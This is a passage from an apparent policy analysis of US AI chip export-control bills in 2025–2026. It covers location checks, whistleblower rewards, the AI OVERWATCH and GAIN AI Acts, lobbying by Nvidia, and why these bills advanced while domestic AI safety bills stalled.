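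In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for Chinese buyers, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The bill would strengthen the Chinese government's argument, since the May text covered every foreign country and would have applied even to chips that China bought legally.

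Other buyers might have doubts too. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an article in DQIndia, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression of growing American control. Publishing the software's code, as Nvidia has done with part of Fleet Intelligence, would let buyers check what it does, but it wouldn't reassure those who distrust the US government whatever the code contains. They might prefer an inspection, which later versions of the bill allow.

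### Would the bill cost American companies sales?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects location checks to require extra components and power, which would slow chips down and push foreign customers toward Chinese suppliers. This objection applies to checks that need new hardware, but hardly to timing a chip's reply, which the chip can compute in a moment. IAPS thinks Nvidia could add this feature through an update. Audits would not affect the chips' performance but would cost more in staff and travel. The Congressional Budget Office's $12 million estimate covers the government's costs but excludes what exporters would spend to meet the new license conditions.

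Supporters argue that the bill would increase sales. If officials fear that chips sold to a country will end up in China, they can either restrict the whole country or tolerate the smuggling. Reliable checks would let them approve sales to honest buyers there. The industry is divided over the bill, but six companies made this argument in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, predicting "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

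But the bill doesn't guarantee any of those benefits. The May version directed the Secretary to send Congress recommendations for more flexible export rules, which the Secretary could decline to adopt. The summer drafts were slightly more concrete, since they directed the Secretary to develop incentives, including faster licensing, for companies that adopted improved checks. A company that paid for the checks in the first year could still wait as long for a license as before.

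The deadlines are also a problem for supporters. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the checks wouldn't have to start until December 2027. The study of better mechanisms would be due a year after that, and the Secretary could wait until December 2030 to require any of them. At the average rate in the estimate Tavenner cites, smugglers would move about 225,000 more chips into China before the first check. These are the latest dates the bill allows, and Rehman wants Americans to press the Commerce Department to act much sooner.

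### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

BIS might learn from a location check that 1,000 chips have disappeared in Malaysia, but not who took them. An employee of the reseller might know, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, by Senators Mark Warner (D-Virginia) and Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota), would pay that employee to tell BIS. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

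BIS would set up a secure website for reports. If an informant's original information led to a fine, the informant would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money BIS collected, so the reward on a $100 million fine would be $10 million to $30 million. Known criminals and terrorists couldn't claim a reward, nor could federal employees who were doing their jobs. The bill would also protect informants' identities and bar retaliation against them.

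BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The fines would fund the entire program. It is modeled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Warner's office says that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each handled deals worth more than $100 million, so many people should have something to report.

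The rewards, which range from ten to thirty percent of the fine collected, would work best against companies with money and property that American courts can reach. If the smuggler is a shell company in Hong Kong that closes before BIS can collect, the informant gets nothing. A clerk who stops a shipment before anyone breaks the law would also get nothing, because there would be no fine.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved the bill, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Rounds, who said in 2024 that there was no national emergency on AI, now calls AI chip smuggling a grave national security concern.

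## Limits on chip sales: the GAIN AI Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the defense bill

BIS sets the limits on chip sales, and the Chip Security Act and the whistleblower bill would help it enforce them. BIS changed the limits four times between January 2025 and November 2026. Congress has tried twice to write its own. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, passed the Senate in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final defense bill two months later. The AI OVERWATCH Act is stricter, and in December 2026 it was much closer to becoming law.

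### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. Eighteen close allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could have bought unlimited advanced chips. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could have bought almost none. Most other countries would have had a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, enough for one 29,000-chip training cluster but not two. Companies that met security standards would have had extra room.

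The rule also required a license to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It combined an export control with the compute threshold from Biden's executive order, and none of the later chip bills combines the two.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. Congress had no part in either decision.

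### American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted a limit that a new administration couldn't cancel. The text of his GAIN AI Act, printed in the Congressional Record (2025) that September, set out two policies. The government would refuse export licenses for the most powerful chips, those scoring 4,800 or more on BIS's performance measure. It would also withhold less advanced chips from China and other "countries of concern" while American buyers were waiting for the same chips.

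Under the GAIN AI Act, if Nvidia had 10,000 chips ready for a company in Shenzhen while a start-up in Ohio was waiting for 500 of the same model, Nvidia would have had to supply the start-up first. This requirement would have worked almost like a ban during a shortage but had no effect during a glut. It would also have done little to limit sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China and few American buyers were waiting for.

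Nvidia and the administration argued that selling chips to China was good for American security because Chinese companies would then depend on American technology instead of Huawei's, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). The argument is serious but holds only if Chinese companies would otherwise switch to Huawei and Beijing would let them stay dependent on Nvidia.

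The Senate passed a defense bill that included Banks's proposal on October 9, 2025, according to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*. The vote was 77 to 20, but it was on the whole defense bill, so it doesn't show how many senators cared about the chip proposal. Nvidia then lobbied against the proposal with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop him.

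The negotiators were willing to address China in the final text. In December, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott praised it for limiting American investment that could help China's military, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025). The text also extended the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule for large training runs. The chip provision was the only one that Nvidia and the White House worked together to oppose.

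The same month, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. Banks says the rule that followed in January 2026 adopted the main ideas of his bill. The rule did cap shipments to China, but BIS can remove the cap as easily as it added it.

### Which chips the AI OVERWATCH Act covers

Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, in response to the H200 decision. His committee advanced it in January despite objections from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser (Reuters, *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*, 2026). Banks introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts.

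Under the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), BIS would have to require a license for every advanced data-center chip sold to a buyer in a country of concern. These countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add others that are already under American arms embargoes. The requirement would also apply to buyers elsewhere whose parent company is headquartered in one of these countries, such as a German subsidiary of China's Tencent. BIS couldn't issue a general license, which would approve a whole class of sales at once.

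The bill divides chips into two groups. BIS could approve a "covered" chip after notifying Congress, but it would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" chip. A chip is restricted if its performance score is at least 21,000, or if it scores at least 1,600 and delivers that performance in a small enough area. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the 21,000 limit falls to 4,800.

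| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Group | Sale to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | Covered | Possible after notice to Congress |
| H200 | 16,000 | Covered | Possible after notice to Congress |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Restricted | Refused |
| A new chip as fast as the H200, first sold in 2027 | 16,000 | Restricted | Refused |

The H20 scores just under the bill's lowest processing limits, but the bill still covers it because its memory can move about 4,000 gigabytes of data per second. The bill covers any data-center graphics chip that moves 1,400 or more.

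The rule in the last row would close the gap that Nvidia used in 2022 and 2023, when it designed chips for China to stay just below the limits. Under this bill, Nvidia could keep selling the H200 with BIS's permission but couldn't replace it with a newer chip of the same speed. It could still design another chip as weak as the H20.

Mast's original House bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), had no restricted group of chips and would have let BIS license even Blackwell chips after notifying Congress. Lawfare reported that the House version also had two tiers by late January, and that some critics would have preferred to ban all AI chip exports to China.

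### How long the ban would last

Banks's April text sets no end date for the ban, but it lets BIS change the definition of a restricted chip starting 24 months after the government sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". BIS could then raise the limit until Blackwell chips fell below it, if a majority of an interagency committee agreed and the change didn't harm national security.

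In July Banks accepted a shorter ban. The version he announced for the defense bill lasts 18 months, down from two years according to *Tech* (2026), a news item his office reposted. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026 and the ban starts that day, it will end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. His administration could approve Blackwell sales in those months, although Blackwell will be a fairly old design by then.

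The April text also contains a second, less noticed ban. It would cancel every existing license to sell covered chips to countries of concern. Until two weeks after submitting the Victory Strategy, BIS would have to refuse any new application within one business day. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it in a month if it wanted to sell H200s, or leave it unfinished for years if it didn't.

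The strategy would have to assess whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips, which is the question behind Nvidia's argument. It would also estimate what Chinese developers could do if they had only Chinese chips made on Chinese machines. These are the right questions, but Congress would be asking them after imposing the ban. That order makes sense if wrongly allowing a sale is harder to undo than wrongly blocking one.

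### The 30-day window

Before approving a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees and wait 30 days. It would have to certify, among other things, that:

- the buyer has not helped and will not help China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking, even indirectly
- the sale won't hurt the American defense industry, including the supply of chips to American buyers
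- the sale won't reduce the American lead in total computing power

These conditions are nearly impossible to meet if read literally. Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services, so BIS would have trouble vouching for any large Chinese buyer. Every chip sold to China also adds to China's computing power, which narrows the American lead a little. But BIS would write the certificates itself, so an official who wanted to approve a sale could call the effect too small to matter.

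The supply condition comes from the GAIN AI Act and has become weaker. Mast's original text required BIS to certify that chipmakers could get enough parts to meet all American demand. The Senate text requires only that the sale not make supply worse. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, argues that American companies shouldn't have to wait behind customers in countries of concern.

The House bill would also let Congress block a sale, using a procedure that dates from a 1976 law on arms exports. Congress would have to enact a joint resolution within the 30 days. A president whose own administration had proposed the sale would probably veto it. The president has ten days to decide, not counting Sundays. If he used all of them, both chambers would have to pass the resolution by about day 18 and override the veto almost as soon as it arrived.

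The arms export procedure has shown how hard this is. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

Mast's first text gave these resolutions a fast track, so that opponents couldn't delay them indefinitely in the Senate. His June 2026 amendment for the House defense bill keeps the resolutions but drops the fast track. Without the fast track, the clause gives Congress almost no new power, since Congress can already pass a law against any sale. The amendment also seems to contain a drafting mistake. If the notice arrives in the summer, when members are often away, BIS must wait 60 days instead of 30, but Congress still has only 30 days to enact a resolution.

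The Senate's April text included no resolution for blocking a sale. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the version leaders agreed on in December gives Congress 30 days to block one. Advance notice of sales could be valuable even if Congress never manages to block any, because BIS normally keeps license applications confidential. Under the bill, two committees would learn who wanted the chips and how many, and could call officials in to explain a sale before it happened.

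### An easier path for American companies abroad

The AI OVERWATCH Act would also loosen some controls. A "trusted United States person" could ship covered chips to its own data centers in most countries without a license. For example, Amazon could qualify and send H200s to a site in Malaysia as long as it still owned and controlled them. BIS's November 2026 rule contains a similar exemption, but the bill would put one into law.

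To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The Diffusion Rule set the same condition for American companies seeking special status. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. The company would also need security standards, annual audits or attestations and, in the Senate text, "robust know-your-customer standards". Mast presented this part of the bill as a way to speed up American AI exports. It also gives large cloud companies a reason to support a bill that Nvidia opposes.

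### The MATCH Act

A ban on selling chips to China will matter less once China can make equally good ones. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, is meant to delay that by restricting China's access to chipmaking machines. Most of the important machines come from a few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so controls on American products alone aren't enough. The bill would push allied governments to adopt the same limits and would have the administration extend American controls to their companies if those governments didn't.

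Its supporters include James Risch, an Idaho Republican, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). Negotiators have since softened it. The United States would first have to hold talks with its main allies, who would get 150 days to bring their rules into line. ASML could also keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier version would have banned that work. The concession matters because lithography machines need regular maintenance and China bought many before any ban. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

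### July to October 2026

On July 14, Banks announced that he had got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027. The managers' amendment, a package of changes that the defense bill's leaders offer together, would also include the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), his office said the AI OVERWATCH Act "codifies" Trump's own restrictions, which made it easier for Republicans to support.

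The announcement was a little early. On the same day, Democrats blocked the Senate from starting debate on the defense bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Several of them supported the chip bills, but an amendment can't pass while the Senate isn't debating the bill it amends. In mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' defense bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, they still had to use the Senate committee's version.

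Within days of the amendment, Beijing nevertheless denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

In mid-July the White House had not publicly stated a position on the three bills. By August it opposed them, Semafor reported. Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, still asked House Republican leaders in a letter to include the bills in the final text.

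*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or weaken the chip provisions. The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act. The timing seemed to favor the companies, because Trump was about to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and had a reason to keep chip sales available as a concession. Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not take part in the talks. She, Schumer and Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference about the meeting on September 23.

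### The Huang affair

In November, Huang resigned after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for Beijing, which denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

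Nvidia had been the bills' most effective opponent, but it was suddenly in a poor position to lobby. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress". Lawmakers were then pressing for the three bills from July and the Remote Access Security Act. Negotiators later added remote access provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act, leaving three bills.

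The scandal also damaged the Commerce Department. Lawmakers criticized Secretary Howard Lutnick because the administration had refused to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies, and two people told Reuters that White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the chip controls, "We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). BIS issued its new rule that month at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which was unusual because the bureau is part of the Commerce Department.

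Bessent's remark could be an argument against new laws, since enforcement can improve without a ban. But many lawmakers no longer trusted the administration to enforce the rules. The GAIN AI Act had failed partly because enough lawmakers were willing to leave chip policy to Trump.

Nvidia reinstated Huang, with Trump's help, 11 days after he resigned. On December 1, two House committees interviewed him about the affair and Nvidia's exports.

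### The Senate hearing and Scott's approval

Scott was the last person who had to agree to the bills. Leaders in both chambers had already accepted them for the final defense bill, with only minor changes, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). Scott gave his approval on December 3, shortly before opening a televised Banking Committee hearing with Huang as the witness. He also ordered Nvidia to preserve its records on alleged chip diversion, its internal export reviews and its communications with the Justice Department, according to *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation* (Williams and Cirrone, 2026).

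At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Warren accused him of lying about what he knew. She supports all three bills and said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

Huang also told the committee that American companies should get the most advanced chips first. Banks had proposed roughly this in 2025, and he asked why Nvidia had spent so much to defeat it. "You're saying you're for it?" he asked, and reminded Huang that he had called the bill harmful to the United States. Huang replied that he didn't remember saying so and didn't know the bill's details.

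Nvidia may also have less to lose than it did a year ago. It has stopped selling the H200 in China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales wouldn't reduce its current business. Nvidia is probably more worried that once Congress has banned one generation of chips by law, it will find it easy to extend the ban to the next.

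### What Trump might do

Trump has said several times that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips or the newer Vera Rubin chips. He does not appear to have said whether he would accept a law banning their sale to China. In his dealings with Xi, he can offer to relax his own policy but not a ban passed by Congress. That may explain how his administration can oppose a bill whose sponsor describes it as Trump's own policy.

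Trump would find it harder to reject limits on chip sales if they were part of the defense bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects Trump, who wants higher military spending and money for the Iran war, to sign almost anything in the bill for that reason (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)). Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, two days before its term ended. If this year's final votes slip into late December, Congress will have very little time to override another veto.

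The defense bill could still fail for reasons unrelated to chips. The House passed its version by only four votes, and Senate Democrats have already blocked the bill once. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Marketplace published his estimate on the morning of December 3, before most people knew of Scott's approval, so the odds are probably somewhat better now.

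As of December 4, leaders were expected to publish the final text within days. At a defense conference in California that weekend, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the chip export controls. He cited a new survey by the conference's organizers, in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

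If the defense bill fails, the sponsors of the three chip bills will have to start again in January, with a Senate Banking Committee under Democratic control. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, has been asking for all three bills and may well be its next chair.

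## Why the export-control bills advanced and the domestic ones did not

The export bills had two large advantages. The bills build on an existing law and licensing bureau, and both parties largely agree that China shouldn't get the best American chips. The GAIN AI Act had both advantages and still failed in December 2025. The chip bills were doing better a year later mainly because Trump had loosened sales to China, which gave Congress a decision to reverse, and because a scandal had weakened Nvidia.

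| Measure | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Agency | Law it builds on | Committee | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order, 2023 | AI developers, owners of large clusters | A training run above 10^26 FLOP, or a very large cluster | BIS | Defense Production Act of 1950 | None | Took effect; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Romney bill, 2024 | AI developers, data center owners, sellers of chips and cloud computing | Mainly the release of a model trained above 10^26 FLOP | New Commerce office | None | Senate Commerce | Expired after 15 days |
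| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, 2025 | AI developers | A training run above 10^26 FLOP | Energy Department | None | Senate Commerce | Still in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | AI developers | A model above 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and spending | Commerce Department | None | House Energy and Commerce | Still in committee in September |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Chip exporters | Selling advanced chips abroad, in some cases while Americans wait for them | BIS | 2018 export control law | None; an amendment to the defense bill | Passed the Senate; left out of the final bill |
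| Remote Access Security Act, 2025 | Cloud companies with foreign customers | Foreign use of a controlled chip that could pose a serious risk | BIS | 2018 export control law | House Foreign Affairs, Senate Banking | Passed the House; related language now in the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Chip Security Act, 2025 | Chip exporters | Shipping an advanced chip abroad | BIS | 2018 export control law | House Foreign Affairs, Senate Banking | Expected in the defense bill |
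| AI OVERWATCH Act, 2025 | Chip exporters | Selling an advanced chip to a buyer from a country of concern | BIS | 2018 export control law | House Foreign Affairs, Senate Banking | Expected in the defense bill |

The MATCH Act, also expected in the defense bill, covers chipmaking machines instead of chips.

Votes, dates and legal texts are public. But members of Congress rarely explain why they let a bill die, so any account of their motives is partly inference.

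### A law and an agency that already existed

BIS already has a list of controlled chips, a formula for scoring them and officials who decide on licenses. Legis1, a legislative news service, says the Chip Security Act would add technical enforcement to the restrictions in the 2018 law. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need only ten more employees to administer the act.

The sponsors of the domestic bills had to design much more than the sponsors of the export-control bills did. Romney's bill needed a new office with a Senate-confirmed head. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing AI models, with no new money. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, whom the government would first have to license. A senator could object to any of these arrangements without taking a position on whether AI is dangerous.

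Biden's reporting rule fits this explanation. It is the only domestic measure in the table that took effect, and it also relied on BIS and an existing law. But Congress had written that law to supply the military, which gave critics an easy objection.

The GAIN AI Act is an exception, because it was not enacted even though it would have amended the 2018 law and BIS would have enforced it. The same was true of the first Remote Access Security Act, which died in the Senate in 2024. Amending an existing law makes a bill easier to write and cheaper to carry out, but its sponsors still need enough votes to pass it.

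### Friendlier committees

The chip bills had a friendlier committee than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill did. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Remote Access Security Act 51 to 0 and the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, and its chair, Brian Mast, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 without a vote.

The Senate Banking Committee was no more receptive to the chip bills for most of this period. It kept the Remote Access Security Act in committee for most of 2026, and its chair, Tim Scott, didn't signal support for the chip bills until December 3. The bills' supporters tried to pass them through the defense bill, but they still needed Scott's consent.

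Other committees were also willing to act on AI. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would write the federal AI standards center into law, and eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September. The standards center bill would not require any company to cooperate, so the domestic bills that stalled may have done so more because they imposed duties on developers than because they dealt with AI.

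A chair also tends to schedule bills that other members already support, so the unanimous votes in Foreign Affairs may be a result of the agreement on China rather than a separate cause of the bills' progress.

### Agreement on China

At the December 3 hearing, Scott, the Republican chair, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, made much the same complaint. Scott said, "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized," and Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of risking national security to increase the company's profits (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Jim Banks called it the most bipartisan hearing he had ever been in, IANS reported.

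AI bills often have sponsors from both parties. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Romney's bill and the FRONTIER Act all did, but each started with two to six sponsors. The House version of the Chip Security Act started with eight, and by Legis1's count 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats now support it.

Banks also defended the GAIN AI Act in terms of China. In September 2025, he called it an "America First amendment" and said he didn't know how anybody could be against it, according to the New York Times report *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*.

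Many people opposed the GAIN AI Act, several for reasons that had little to do with China. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the bill had strayed from national security into industrial policy. It would have rationed less advanced chips that Chinese companies were otherwise allowed to buy, to fix a shortage that Nvidia said didn't exist.

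Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objected that foreign buyers would have less reason to negotiate a deal if an American company could step in at the last minute and take the chips. A senator who wanted to be tough on China could therefore oppose the bill as protectionism.

That is harder to do with the AI OVERWATCH Act. It has the same Senate sponsor as the earlier bill, builds on the same law and faces the same opponent in Nvidia, but it bans sales of the most powerful chips outright and keeps only a weak condition about American supply. Comparing the two bills is the closest this history comes to an experiment, but too much else changed between December 2025 and December 2026 for anyone to know how much the new design mattered.

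Romney's bill is a poor test of whether concern about China explains which bills advanced. Although its title included "American Dominance", its duties fell mostly on American developers, and it had only 15 days to attract support.

Republicans aren't completely united on chips either. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued for leaving the provisions out of the defense bill to protect the American chip industry. His column appeared on November 17, after the news about Huang broke.

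### The change of president

Trump ended Biden's reporting rule on his first day back in office, and his preference for voluntary agreements has since made a domestic law harder to pass. But the domestic proposals had also stalled under Biden, when Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House. Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework in 2023 and Romney's group published its own in April 2024, but neither got a vote.

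The chip bills did not have Trump's support either. His White House worked with Nvidia to defeat the GAIN AI Act, and by August 2026 it opposed the three current bills.

Trump's policies may have unintentionally helped the export-control bills. While Biden's officials kept tightening chip controls, Congress had less reason to write its own. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act only after Trump approved H200 sales to China, and Chow noted in July that the three bills were advancing while the administration loosened restrictions.

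Trump undid both Biden's reporting rule and some limits on chip sales. Congress has moved to write limits on chip sales into law but has done almost nothing to restore the reporting rule. The change of president therefore helps explain why chip bills became urgent in 2025 and 2026, but not why Congress treated the two reversals so differently.

### Who pays

The export bills would cost chipmakers lost sales and the expense of checking on their products, while AI developers would bear the costs of the domestic bills. Both groups can afford to lobby against them. Nvidia spent $10 million lobbying to sell chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Sources told CBS that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

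AI investors and executives have their own political fund, Leading the Future. Its contributors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to a report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

The bigger difference may be who benefits from the bills. A ban on selling chips to China hurts Nvidia, but it could leave American AI companies with more chips and weaker Chinese rivals. Anthropic has supported stronger chip controls, six companies endorsed the Chip Security Act, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would make it easier for American cloud companies to send chips to their own data centers abroad. A testing law gives companies less reason to lobby for it, because most of its benefits would go to the public.

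The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed unanimously, fits this explanation. It pays informants out of fines, so it costs hardly anyone except smugglers. The GAIN AI Act fits poorly, because the American companies that buy chips would have gained from it directly.

They may not have felt much need for it. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was among those who argued that American companies weren't short of high-end chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

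The companies don't form two clear groups either. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had urged Washington to take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Nvidia has also opposed some rules for AI developers. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, argued against separate state AI laws when he met Trump in 2025, shortly before negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

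The three export-control bills have advanced despite opposition from companies that would bear their costs. A former congressional staff member described Nvidia as the biggest opponent of both the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, also opposed all three bills. Legis1 suggests that the Chip Security Act hasn't met the kind of corporate opposition that could split its supporters, which seems too optimistic given this resistance.

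### Scandals and break-ins

The House committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro over alleged chip smuggling. The news about Huang helped all the chip bills in November. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress, with many Republicans calling for tighter controls.

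But the bills were already advancing before the scandal. In July, four months earlier, senators were preparing to put all three into the defense bill. By November the main remaining obstacle was Trump. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which supports the bills, told Reuters that supporters still had to win over the White House. He thought siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt the administration.

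The administration stood by Huang anyway. Trump called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI expected Trump to get Huang back at Nvidia in exchange for lawmakers getting more control over chips (Marketplace, *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026). No one has shown that the two sides made such a deal.

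Supporters of domestic rules could also point to dramatic events. After the AI break-ins of summer 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their testing bill, but the result was a voluntary accord.

By November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved all three chip bills, so their supporters could use the scandal immediately, while the testing bill had spent a year in committee without a vote. The scandal also damaged the chip bills' most effective opponent. The break-ins embarrassed AI companies but did less to discredit Trump and Republican leaders in Congress, who were the ones blocking domestic rules.

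### Doubts about compute thresholds

Doubts about compute thresholds probably don't explain why the domestic bills stalled. Researchers such as Sara Hooker have argued that a fixed amount of training compute is a poor guide to danger, but proposals that relied less on a threshold also stalled. The 2023 licensing framework had no compute threshold and never became a bill. The FRONTIER Act, which bases its heaviest duties on revenue and spending, was still in committee in September. When House Republicans attacked Biden's reporting rule in 2024, they mostly objected to his use of a wartime law and to regulating AI developers at all.

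Chip controls also depend on fixed numerical thresholds. Nvidia has designed chips to stay below them, but this has not discouraged Congress from writing more thresholds into law.

Like compute thresholds, the case for chip controls rests on the assumption that more compute generally produces more capable AI. In June, Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that compute is likely to decide the competition with China because "frontier AI increasingly rewards scale." Feith estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Such a gap would matter much less if the assumption were wrong.

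The explanation with the least evidence is that lawmakers rejected the domestic bills because they doubted that 10^26 FLOP was the right threshold. A lawmaker could reasonably have that doubt and still believe that compute matters a great deal, but there is no sign that many rejected a domestic bill for that reason.

### Did safety groups choose the China argument because it could win?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) changed its language between 2024 and 2025. In December 2024, MacKenzie's statement for the group praised Romney's bill as a safeguard against misuse and misalignment. By September 2025, Trump was president, and ARI's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) called the act an "America First pro-innovation, market-based approach". ARI's president, Brad Carson, said in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act* that "every advanced chip sold abroad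 is a chip the U.S. cannot use".

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes its case for the Chip Security Act almost entirely in terms of national security. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* compares selling chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters. It mentions Chinese missile research, the surveillance of Uyghurs and the American chips found in Russian weapons. It also warns that the United States, which it says has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity to China's 15%, could lose its lead. It doesn't mention the danger of an AI system escaping human control.

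Neither group appears to have said it chose these arguments because they could win. Both very likely considered what would persuade a Republican Congress, since that is part of lobbying. But the change in language doesn't show that they were hiding their real reasons.

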